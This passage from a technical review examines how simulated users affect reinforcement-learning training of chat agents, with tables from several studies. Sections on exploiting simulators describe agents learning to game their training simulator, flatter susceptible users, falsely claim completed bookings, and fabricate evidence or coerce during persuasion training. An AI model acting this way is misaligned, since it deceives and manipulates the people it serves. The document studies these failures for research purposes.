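| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
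| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The simulator correctly predicted that training had made chatbot A worse. It also predicted statistically significant increases for B and C, but with real users the increase for B could have been due to chance and the rate for C fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues describe the direction as consistent for all three, but their own figures for C contradict this. A developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected all three new versions, although the real data gave a clear reason to reject only A.

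## Training experiments in which the simulator is varied

A simulator can score well on realism and still train a poor agent. Researchers can compare simulators by training agents the same way except for the simulator, then testing which agents perform better. Suh and colleagues did this and had people talk to the trained agents. Three other experiments varied the simulator but tested the agents with other models in the user's role or with LLM judges.

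### Four simulators, one agent

Suh and colleagues train a small language model without tools, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the agent. The four simulators all come from one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Every run uses the same starting model, GRPO settings, reward judges and scoring instructions, and covers about 100,000 simulated conversations.

Three of the simulators are role-players. The *basic role-player* writes every message itself from a short goal, the *seeded role-player* starts with a real WildChat user's message, and the *persona role-player* also gets a random character. Even the basic prompt asks the simulated user to make occasional mistakes and, if they know little about the subject, perhaps miss incorrect statements. The persona role-player's impatient character answers clarifying questions with "just guess" or "pick one", which gives the agent a reason not to ask. All rollouts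 in a GRPO group share the same character. Otherwise, a rollout with a difficult character could get a negative advantage even if the agent did nothing wrong.

The fine-tuned simulator, which also receives a goal, was trained on 268,636 English WildChat conversations. Like the seeded role-player, it starts with a real first message. An LLM wrote the goals by summarising finished conversations, so a goal may contain requirements that the user added later. But the role-playing simulators receive goals from the same source, so this probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the four.

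### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two agents. The agents' replies appeared side by side, and the participant chose the better one. The conversation then continued from that reply, for at least five turns. The study included only three agents: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

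| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic role-player against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player therefore made no detectable difference to people, although a small gain or loss remains possible. Participants often described the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and aware of context, but some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked that the agent trained with the role-player wrote complete drafts, but often found the drafts stiff and full of bullet points. The preference is therefore partly about writing style, which has little to do with mistakes.

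The side-by-side design also provides little evidence about recovery. If one agent misunderstands a request, the participant can choose the other's reply, and the conversation continues without the misunderstanding. Each agent then responds to a history that the other may have partly written. The participants judged individual replies, so the study can't show whether an agent could recover from its own mistake.

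### The first message and the later ones

The fine-tuned simulator differs from the basic role-player both in being fine-tuned and in starting with a real user's message. The study with people can't separate the effects of these two differences, but WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, can help. The agent writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three LLM judges that weren't involved in the training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

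| Agent trained with | Requirements met | Win rate against no training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Seeded role-player | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona role-player | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator are 7.9 points apart, and the real first message alone accounts for 3.0 of those points. Comparing the fine-tuned simulator with the seeded role-player better isolates the effect of the later messages, since both start with real messages. In that comparison, the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of the time. How the simulated user responds to the agent therefore matters, but the study with people probably overstates its importance.

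The agent in the last row of the table trained without a simulated user. It practised writing the next reply in recorded conversations, with the same judges and algorithm. It beat all three agents trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this agent because the test has the same format as its training. In live conversations with five simulators, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 lower than the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator. People never compared these two agents, so the evidence for training with even a good simulator rather than recordings depends on tests with simulators.

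WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, because it learned from the same population of users who supplied the benchmark. This objection applies less to the study with people. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2), and there was no clear difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mainly on problem-solving ability. A τ-bench task such as changing a flight also has one correct result, but the agent has to learn from the customer what that result is. It is therefore hard to predict from the WildBench categories how much the simulator would matter in τ-bench.

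Suh and colleagues trained one agent of each size with each simulator. Their margins of error account for chance differences between tasks or participants, but not between training runs. A second run with the same simulator could produce a somewhat better or worse agent, so the small differences in the table are less certain than the margins suggest.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model as the simulated user had a clear benefit only when the simulator was fine-tuned. Agents trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the WildBench requirements, respectively. Agents trained with a persona role-player met 57.7% when the original model played the role, 57.5% when the newer Qwen3-14B did, and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B, also a newer model. They suggest that a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users better,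 whereas a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without sounding more like a real user.

The contrast between role-players and fine-tuned simulators is less sharp than the paper suggests when it claims that a larger role-player brings no significant gain. The agent trained with the Qwen3-32B role-player beat the one trained with the Qwen3-14B role-player 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes a tie. Among fine-tuned simulators, only the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters made a clear difference.

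The explanation doesn't fit the fine-tuned simulators perfectly either. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts real users' words, so lower is better. Moving from the 7- to the 14-billion-parameter simulator lowered perplexity from 4.85 to 4.22 but barely improved the agent. Moving to the largest simulator lowered it only to 4.01, yet the agent improved by 3.3 points. The drop in perplexity is therefore not a reliable guide to how much an agent will improve.

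The type of simulator still mattered more than its size. The agent trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator won 57.4% of comparisons against the agent trained with the Qwen3-32B role-player.

### Cross-simulator evaluation

*Cross-simulator evaluation* tests an agent with simulators other than the one it trained against. The table below gives the judges' scores, from 0 to 100, with a different simulator playing the user in each row. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, which no agent trained against. It was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer ChatGPT models.

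| User in the test | No training | Basic role-player | Seeded role-player | Persona role-player | Fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Seeded role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

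The agent trained with the basic role-player would look best, at 88.5, if developers tested each agent only with the simulator it had trained against. With either fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scores about 73, roughly 10 points below the agent trained with the first fine-tuned simulator. The latter agent has the highest score in every row, including the rows for role-players it did not train with.

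Training with the basic role-player raised the agent's score by 20.0 points with that role-player and by 12.0 points with the fine-tuned simulator. About 60% of the gain therefore carried over to an unfamiliar simulator, so Suh and colleagues' claim that agents trained with role-players fail to generalise is too strong. The gain with people was close to zero, although the people had different tasks and chose between replies instead of grading conversations. The judges in this table also supplied the training rewards, so part of the 12.0-point gain may come from the agent learning what these judges score highly.

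The researchers also examined how the gap changes with the length of the conversation. For the agents trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the seeded role-player, they calculated

Δ_t(u) = r_t(fine-tuned, u) − r_t(seeded, u)

where r_t is an agent's average score in conversations of t turns with user u. When the seeded role-player was the user, the gap stayed about the same at every length. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both agents scored lower in longer conversations, but the agent trained with the seeded role-player fell further behind. This fits the idea that small differences between users add up over several turns.

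However, a conversation ends when the simulated user decides to leave, so the long conversations may be the ones that were already going badly. Following the same conversations turn by turn would separate the two explanations. In the study with people, where everyone had at least five turns, the advantage of the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow over the turns, but the uncertainty intervals for single turns are wide.

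### From writing help to customer service

These results come from a small agent in English conversations of about five turns, with rewards from LLM judges. The tests with people covered only writing tasks. Suh and colleagues expect their fine-tuned simulator to have trouble following τ-bench's detailed instructions because it was trained only on short goals and open-ended chats.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. Gul and colleagues gave several simulators tasks with one to seven requirements. A conversation counted as valid if the simulated user mentioned at least 80% of the requirements, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out the task, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, produced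 valid conversations only 14.1% of the time. Gul and colleagues achieved 46.2% with UserLM-2.0, which they trained by reinforcement learning to cover the task and to fool a detector that they regularly retrained.

The simulator that trained the agent people liked best in the human study often fails to carry out the task it is given. This may do little harm in creative writing, where a user can leave out a detail and still get a good text. It would do more harm in a task with a database check, because the agent would lose the reward whenever the simulated customer left out a required detail, such as a new date. For such tasks, a prompted simulator that states its request accurately but reacts unnaturally might train the agent better. None of these studies compared the two kinds of simulator in τ-bench training and then tested the resulting agents on people.

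### MIMESIS and its private thoughts

Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS to avoid both problems. They trained it in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the first stage, it learned to predict users' messages in recorded conversations. In the second, it learned from the users' own reports to write a private thought before each message.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on simulation tasks, including one for the 13 difficult behaviours. In this task, MIMESIS plays a customer who, for example, won't answer a clarifying question properly, while a fixed support agent tries to help. The reward depends on whether MIMESIS shows the behaviour at a suitable moment, naturally and without contradicting the customer's situation. MIMESIS loses points for describing the behaviour instead of acting it out. The reward measures how convincingly MIMESIS shows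 a behaviour on request, not whether it does so as often as real users. If MIMESIS refuses to clarify more often than people do, an agent trained with it could learn to stop asking clarifying questions.

The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter version and trained an agent with it as the user across several environments. They trained a second agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and a third with MIMESIS plus a method called *coaching*. They then tested the agents with nine other models as the user in eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained in.

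| Training | Mean score | Range over the nine users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 | 24.51–27.59 |
| MIMESIS as the user | 29.54 | 27.21–31.10 |
| MIMESIS with coaching | 31.09 | 29.72–32.53 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the one trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. It did so even when the user was GPT-5.6, which is probably the most similar of the nine to GPT-5.5. However, the nine results aren't independent, because each compares the same two trained agents. If one training run went unusually well, that agent would probably score higher with every user.

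MIMESIS also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, training data, private thoughts and difficult behaviours, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped the agent. All nine users in this test are models, so whether people would notice an improvement is unknown.

### How the coaching works

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which reply annoyed the customer or why. The coaching method, Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation, uses the simulator's private thought and next message after each reply. A separate model, the coach, reads these along with the conversation and the agent's reply, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.

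The agent never sees this note while it is talking. During the update, a copy of the agent reads the note and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each word of the original reply. Each word then gets the weight

g = σ(β · [log π(word | H, note) − log π(word | H)])

Here π is the agent's policy, H is the conversation so far, and β controls how strongly the weight changes with the word's probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the weight is the word's probability with the note divided by the sum of its probabilities with and without the note. A word whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 with the note gets a weight of 0.67, while one whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1 gets 0.25. The update makes words with higher weights more likely and is added to the usual GRPO update.

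This could help when a simulated customer is dissatisfied but doesn't say so, for example when the customer politely accepts a flight while privately thinking that the agent should have confirmed the date. If all the rollouts succeed, GRPO gets no learning signal, but the coach can still identify the missing question. Because the weights never become negative, coaching can only reinforce a bad reply less strongly, which leaves the task reward to actively discourage it.

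Coaching improved the agent's score with all nine test users, but the gain was only 0.21 points with Gemini-3.8-Flash, and the largest gain, with Claude Opus 5, was 2.57 points. The coach may also recognise a poor reply without the simulator's thoughts. Measuring what the thoughts contribute would require comparing this coach with one that sees only the public conversation.

### The simulator's own rating as the reward

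*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses private reactions more directly. Before each message, its simulated user rates the agent's last reply from 1 to 5 and notes whether the agent followed the instructions. The agent's reward is the average rating over the conversation, so the method needs no separate judge.

The ratings in the simulator's training data were Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of what WildChat users had thought. The researchers checked them against real opinions using 909 conversations that people had rated themselves. The fine-tuned simulator, with 4 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.38 with these ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. The simulator's ratings therefore contain some information about real satisfaction but are far from precise.

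A rating could reveal dissatisfaction that a polite message hides. But simulators with private evaluations missed more of real users' complaints than fine-tuned simulators without such evaluations. The paper suggests that the private evaluations made the simulators more careful about criticising. An agent trained with these simulators might therefore receive a low rating for a mistake but get little practice at answering a complaint about it.

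For the training experiment, the researchers used an agent with 1.5 billion parameters and simulators with 4 billion. They measured the results on WildBench with an LLM judge.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator's rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
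| Fine-tuned, no private evaluation | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with private evaluation | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with private evaluation | Simulator's rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The simulator's rating worked about as well as the separate judge and used less than half as much computation. Changing the simulator made surprisingly little difference. With a separate judge, replacing the prompted simulator with an ordinary fine-tuned one added 0.8 points. In the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, the seeded role-player and the fine-tuned simulator differed by 4.9 points.

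*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes its results as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues. The results fall in the same order, but differences this small could be due to chance, especially since the published spreads come from sampling each trained agent's replies three times, not from repeating the training. The effect may be weaker than in Suh and colleagues' experiments because the models were smaller, or because the agent was rewarded for every turn instead of once per conversation.

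### Calibration to another model

The simulator had a much larger effect in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to tutor students in maths and to edit documents. One simulator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a prompt, and the other was the same model after fine-tuning, which the paper calls calibration. Both simulators could see the correct solution or finished document. The maths score is the percentage of correct final answers, and the editing score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a reference text.

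| Training | Maths | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

In maths, the difference between the two simulators was small compared with the variation between runs. In editing, the prompted simulator made the agent worse than it had been before training, and the agent's output rose from 2,470 tokens per conversation to about 4,000. The calibrated simulator did not make the agent worse, but in editing it was barely better than using recorded conversations.

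The calibrated simulator was trained on turns written by Qwen3-235B instead of by people, and Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test. Wang and colleagues call this test independent of the training simulator, but one of the two simulators had been trained to imitate the test user. The results show that an agent does better when the simulator it trains with resembles the user it is tested with, but not that the calibrated simulator is more realistic.

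### Tests on people and tests on other simulators

Only one of these four experiments, by Suh and colleagues, has results from trained agents talking to people. It gives direct evidence that the simulator used in training can affect which agent people prefer. But it compared only three agents, and participants could avoid a bad reply by choosing the other reply.

Testing with other simulators is cheaper and can cover many more situations, and it is most informative when an agent fails. If an agent's score drops sharply with an unfamiliar simulator, as it did for the agent trained with the basic role-player, the agent has probably adapted to the simulator used in its training.

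Success with several simulators is harder to interpret, because they can all share the same flaw. In the invented flight example, an agent that always guesses the date would succeed every time with nine simulators that all corrected wrong bookings, but only 79% of the time with people. Adding more simulators helps only if some of them react differently to the mistake.

Suh and colleagues propose cross-simulator evaluation as a practical substitute for tests with people. In their data, it correctly identified the better of the two trained agents. But it also gave the agent trained with the basic role-player a large lead over the untrained one, while people had no clear preference between them. Only three agents have results from both kinds of test, so it is too early to say how large a lead with simulators has to be before people notice it.

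## What agents learn to exploit in a single simulator

An agent that scores well only with its training simulator may have learned skills of little use elsewhere. It may also have learned to exploit a weakness in the simulator. According to *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, reinforcement learning pushes an agent to exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulated user. If some prompt can coerce the simulator into cooperating, training at a large enough scale will find it, even if the same prompt wouldn't work on people.

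This requires no intention to cheat, because the update reinforces whatever earned more reward.

### How reward can rise while competence falls

Suppose an agent can handle a flight change in two ways. The proper approach is to ask about the customer's requirements one by one and check them against the available flights. The shortcut is to ask the customer to restate the full request, including any fallback they would accept. The simulated customer recites all this from its prompt, but real customers haven't prepared such a list, so they leave things out. In this invented example, the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time with the training simulator and 50% with anyone else, while the proper approach works equally well with everyone.

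| Stage of training | Success of the proper approach | Share of conversations with the shortcut | Reward with the training simulator | Reward with other users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 75% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Late | 80% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.56 |

Early in training, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts include at least one that uses the shortcut, so the agent mostly learns ordinary skills that help with every user. Later the shortcut spreads because it still earns more reward than the proper approach. The training reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number won't notice the problem.

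The agent in the table can still do the task properly, but it does so in only one conversation out of five. In a real model, the skill might also decay, since training no longer reinforces it.

### The same simulator at two temperatures

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in an actual training run. The paper's method generates customer-service tasks, each with a database that rejects actions forbidden by company policy. The agent earns reward for bringing the database closer to the correct final state and loses some for breaking a rule. The simulated customer does not score the agent, so the agent can exploit it only through their conversation.

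The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once at a sampling temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of each word. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_T = p^(1/T) / (sum of the same expression over all possible words)

If three candidate next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the most likely one to 99.9%. A simulated customer at low temperature therefore reacts to the same message in almost the same way each time.

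The agent trained with this predictable customer earned reward faster and reached a higher level of reward. That alone doesn't prove that it exploited the simulator, because a predictable customer also makes GRPO's comparisons less dependent on luck, which could have helped the agent learn real skills faster.

The tests with another model as the customer are more informative. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the low-temperature agent's score on τ²-bench's retail tasks peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the same agent's scores stayed high throughout. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the low-temperature agent's.

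Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking* and propose that the agent learned phrasings that reliably draw extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the agent had grown used to DeepSeek's wording and become worse at following GPT-4.1's. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell which happened. The comparison also seems to rest on one training run per temperature, and it involves no human customers.

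The experiment also casts some doubt on LOGIGEN's main result. LOGIGEN's best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, which Zeng and colleagues describe as competitive with GPT-5's 80.0%. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and testing of the LOGIGEN agent, whereas GPT-4.1 played the customer when GPT-5 was tested. The LOGIGEN agent trained at temperature 1.0, so its score may well hold up with a different customer, but a fair comparison would test both agents with the same unfamiliar customer.

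A developer could test the agent against a second simulator during training and keep the version from around step 650. But this choice also fits the agent slightly to the second simulator, so the final test needs a third user.

### Simulator collapse

Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 reproduces only the variety the model has learned, so it doesn't guarantee a varied customer. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that LLMs playing users have too little variety. They describe these models as *mode-collapsed*, meaning they keep giving their most typical reply where many are possible. Training on human preferences encourages this, since raters tend to favour text that sounds familiar.

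In *simulator collapse*, an agent overfits to narrow strategies that exploit the dominant behaviour of its training simulator, then does poorly with unfamiliar simulators and with people. Yu and colleagues support this claim with a theoretical analysis and experiments.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the basic mechanism. In Persuasion for Good, one of their three benchmarks, the agent tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. Suppose that reciting statistics persuades 90% of users who respond to facts but only 20% of everyone else. Asking what the user cares about and adapting the appeal persuades 80% of both. If w is the share of users who respond to facts, the success rates are

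statistics = 0.9 · w + 0.2 · (1 − w)

adapting = 0.8

Reciting statistics works better than adapting to the user only if more than 86% of users respond to facts. If half of real people do, statistics persuade 55% of people overall, so the agent should adapt. But if the simulated user responds to facts in 95% of conversations, statistics succeed 86.5% of the time, and training favours reciting them even though that works worse with real people.

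The agent's behaviour then becomes less varied too. Once it recites statistics in nearly every rollout, few groups contain an attempt to adapt, so GRPO can rarely compare adapting with reciting. Yu and colleagues observed such a loss of variety in agents trained with a single simulator.

Besides being too uniform, a simulated user can be too easy to convince. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares six persuaders, one of which uses only trivial arguments. This naive persuader came first with one LLM playing the target and second with another. It came last with a target whose beliefs followed a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how a change in one belief should affect the others. Training an agent with either LLM target would probably reward trivial arguments. Nobody trained an agent in this comparison, though, and the network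 is itself a model of people, so its ranking may not match how people would react.

### Widening the simulator's reactions

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, *Verbalized Sampling*, does not change the simulator's weights. Before each turn, the simulator writes several possible replies with a probability for each, and the conversation continues with a reply drawn from that list. A model that nearly always gives the same reply when asked for one can still write a varied list when asked for several.

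After the wrong booking in the flight example, the list might contain a precise correction, a vague complaint, a silent acceptance and an angry exit. Suppose the simulator gives each a probability of 25%. The probabilities for people in that example were 25%, 25%, 40% and 10%, in the same order, so the simulator's total variation distance from them is 0.15, compared with 0.75 for the lenient simulator. Guessing the date would succeed 79% of the time, as it does with people, so the agent would learn to ask.

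The exact match is a coincidence, and it depends on the model's own probability estimates being reasonable. If the model put 70% on the angry exit and 10% on each of the others, the distance would be 0.60, and the simulator would over-react instead of under-reacting. Variety makes it harder for the agent to rely on a single reaction, but it doesn't ensure that each reaction occurs as often as it does among people.

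The other remedy, *Co-Training*, trains the agent with a population of simulators that also learn. A trick that works on only one simulator gets less reward on average, and it may stop working when that simulator changes.

Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on Persuasion for Good, τ²-bench and CooperBench, a benchmark of cooperation on coding tasks. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with held-out users by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. Typical gains may be considerably smaller. Both methods also preserved more variety in the agent's strategies.

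A study with people found a similar gain, which is some evidence that the agents hadn't merely learned to suit a wider range of LLMs. But the simulators may still have been unrealistic, because an agent can benefit from varied practice even if the mix of simulated users doesn't match the real one.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports similar results in a simpler setting, where LLMs learned to change the beliefs of simulated receivers. LLMs trained with a mixture of receivers changed beliefs more on held-out cases than those trained only with receivers who followed Bayes' rule. Case studies suggest that the LLMs trained with the mixture had learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully.

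In *Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) study agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without further training. They write that limited computing power has kept most research to small populations, and they reduce the computing power needed by letting members of the population share some parameters.

A single frozen simulator can still be useful if its behaviour is varied enough. Phan and colleagues trained an agent with MIMESIS as the only user, and it coped better with unfamiliar simulators than an agent trained with GPT-5.5. The difficult behaviours MIMESIS had learned may have supplied some of the variety that a population of simulators would provide. Nobody has compared a population of such simulators with a single one, so it isn't clear how much more a population would help.

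### When the simulator learns too

Co-Training raises the question of what the simulators should earn reward for. The simplest choice is to give them the agent's reward, so that both sides benefit when the task succeeds. If φ stands for the simulator's weights, they then follow the gradient

∇_φ J = E[ Σ_t A · ∇ log u_φ(x_{t+1} | c, H_t, y_t) ]

This has the same form as the agent's gradient, but it makes user turns that come before success more likely. In practice, these are turns in which the customer volunteers the date, notices the wrong booking or dictates the correction.

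In the flight example, guessing succeeds in 79% of conversations with people, only half of whom object to a wrong booking. A simulator that starts out like these people but shares the agent's reward can raise the success rate to 88% by always objecting, even if the agent doesn't change. If it also words every objection so clearly that the repair always works, the rate reaches 100%, and the realistic simulator has become the lenient one.

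Researchers tried shared rewards before LLM agents became common. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) first trained a booking assistant and a simulated user on human conversations about hotels, trains and similar topics, then updated both with reinforcement learning. In one version, the assistant and simulated user shared a reward for a successful dialogue, minus a small penalty for each turn. In another, each received its own reward at every turn, with the simulated user rewarded for giving new information, asking something new or answering a question correctly.

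| Training | Success when the pair talks to each other | Success on recorded human dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human dialogues only | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| Both sides, shared reward | 71.6% | 69.4% |
| Both sides, separate rewards for each turn | 73.0% | 73.5% |

With the shared reward, success rose by 13.6 points within the pair but by only 2.7 points on recorded dialogues, where the user's side can't adapt to the assistant. Much of the improvement may have come from the simulated user, but part of the problem was the assistant's trouble in understanding the user, since the gain on recorded dialogues was 6.3 points when the assistant received a correct list of the user's requirements, compared with 7.3 for separate rewards. Training only the assistant with the success reward achieved 70.7% success within the pair, so training the simulator as well added less than a point.

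When Tseng and colleagues adapted an agent and its simulated user to new topics with turn-by-turn rewards, the user became more cooperative, and the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 47.3% to 32.6%. That was probably an improvement, because people don't ignore nearly half of an assistant's questions. Human assessors also found the simulated user more human-like after reinforcement learning in 70.5% of comparisons. But many of today's LLM simulators already help the agent too much, so the same push towards cooperation would make them less like real users.

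One could instead reward the simulator for realism, but the simulator can exploit that reward too. Zhu and colleagues warn that a simulator optimised continuously against a fixed discriminator, the model that tells simulated sessions from real ones, would eventually find patterns that score well without being realistic. Their own method works in cycles, each with a fixed set of message pairs and a new discriminator, and they claim that this naturally prevents such reward hacking. The claim is too strong, because the simulator can still pick up a quirk that happened to fool one discriminator, although the next one may detect it.

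In *Joint Training Optimization*, Wu and Hicke train two simulated characters together, rewarding both for bringing the outcome of the conversation close to a chosen level rather than for maximising a score. In the flight example, the simulator would lose reward if guessing succeeded much more often than the 79% observed with people. This removes the incentive to become ever more helpful, but the simulator could still match the target while behaving unrealistically, for instance by accepting too many errors and also leaving too often. Wu and Hicke have so far tested the method only in a minimal clinical simulation.

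*One Model, All Roles* (2026) has one model play every participant in a conversation. The paper reports that the model developed empathy and persuasion in simulated social situations and in the game Werewolf. This approach is risky for an agent that will serve people, because the simulated user shares all of the agent's habits and the two may come to communicate through conventions that no customer knows.

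### Exploiting replies and exploiting ratings

LOGIGEN's agent could exploit only the simulated customer's replies. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that simulated customers concede early, a weakness that an agent could exploit in this way. When the simulator also supplies the reward, the agent can exploit the simulator's ratings too, for example by flattering the user or claiming to have made a booking when it hadn't.

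Developers can test whether an agent is exploiting the simulator's ratings or its replies by changing one at a time. If scores drop when a different judge grades the same conversations, the agent has probably been exploiting the ratings. If scores drop when the judge stays the same but the simulated user changes, the agent has more likely been exploiting the replies.

Exploiting ratings is especially hard to notice when it works on only a few users. Models trained on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) learned to treat susceptible users differently from the rest.

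GRPO can teach an agent to flatter susceptible users even when such users are rare. Suppose 5% of simulated users raise their rating from 0.6 to 1.0 when the agent flatters them. If the agent flatters only these users, its average reward rises by just 0.02, which is easy to overlook. But within a susceptible user's group of rollouts, the flattering replies get as large an advantage as they would if such users were common. Someone who read 20 random conversations afterwards would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

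Some of these tactics would also work on people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade a receiver and rewarded them only for how far the receiver's beliefs shifted. After training, the models used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game, such as coercion, and fabricated evidence more than four times as often. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty.

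A more realistic simulator wouldn't stop the agent from inventing evidence, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true. Testing the agent on other simulators could miss the problem too. If invented evidence convinces most users, simulated or human, the agent will score well with them as well.

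## Training with vaguer, stricter and less cooperative users

Most of the weaknesses that agents exploit in simulated users make those users too easy to serve. The natural remedy is to train with harder users, who withhold details, resist poor suggestions or lose patience, but this helps only if the added difficulty penalises bad behaviour more than good behaviour.

In the invented flight example, asking for the date succeeds 93% of the time and guessing succeeds 79%. If customers become vaguer, so that a guess is wrong 60% of the time instead of 30%, but still answer when asked, guessing succeeds only 58% of the time and the advantage of asking grows from 14 to 35 points. If instead 40% of customers leave whatever the agent does, asking succeeds 56% of the time and guessing 47%, so the advantage shrinks to 8 points. Both changes make the simulator harder, but the second gives the agent less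 reason to ask.

### A stricter user whose emotion is the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to support people in distress. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the agent, it estimates how the user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. The agent's reward is the final score divided by 100. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0.

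The score is one model's estimate of a simulated user's mood, although the paper calls these rewards verifiable. DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the main test, where training raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent from 13.3 to 79.2 when the agent wrote a private plan before each reply.

The researchers then repeated the training with a stricter user who was also more reserved about thoughts and feelings.

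| User in training | Agent plans first | Test with ordinary user | Test with stricter user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Stricter | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The agents trained with the stricter user did worse even when tested with that user, by 15 points with planning and 22 without. A mismatch between training and testing can't explain this gap, because it should have put the other agents at a disadvantage. The stricter user seems to have made learning harder.

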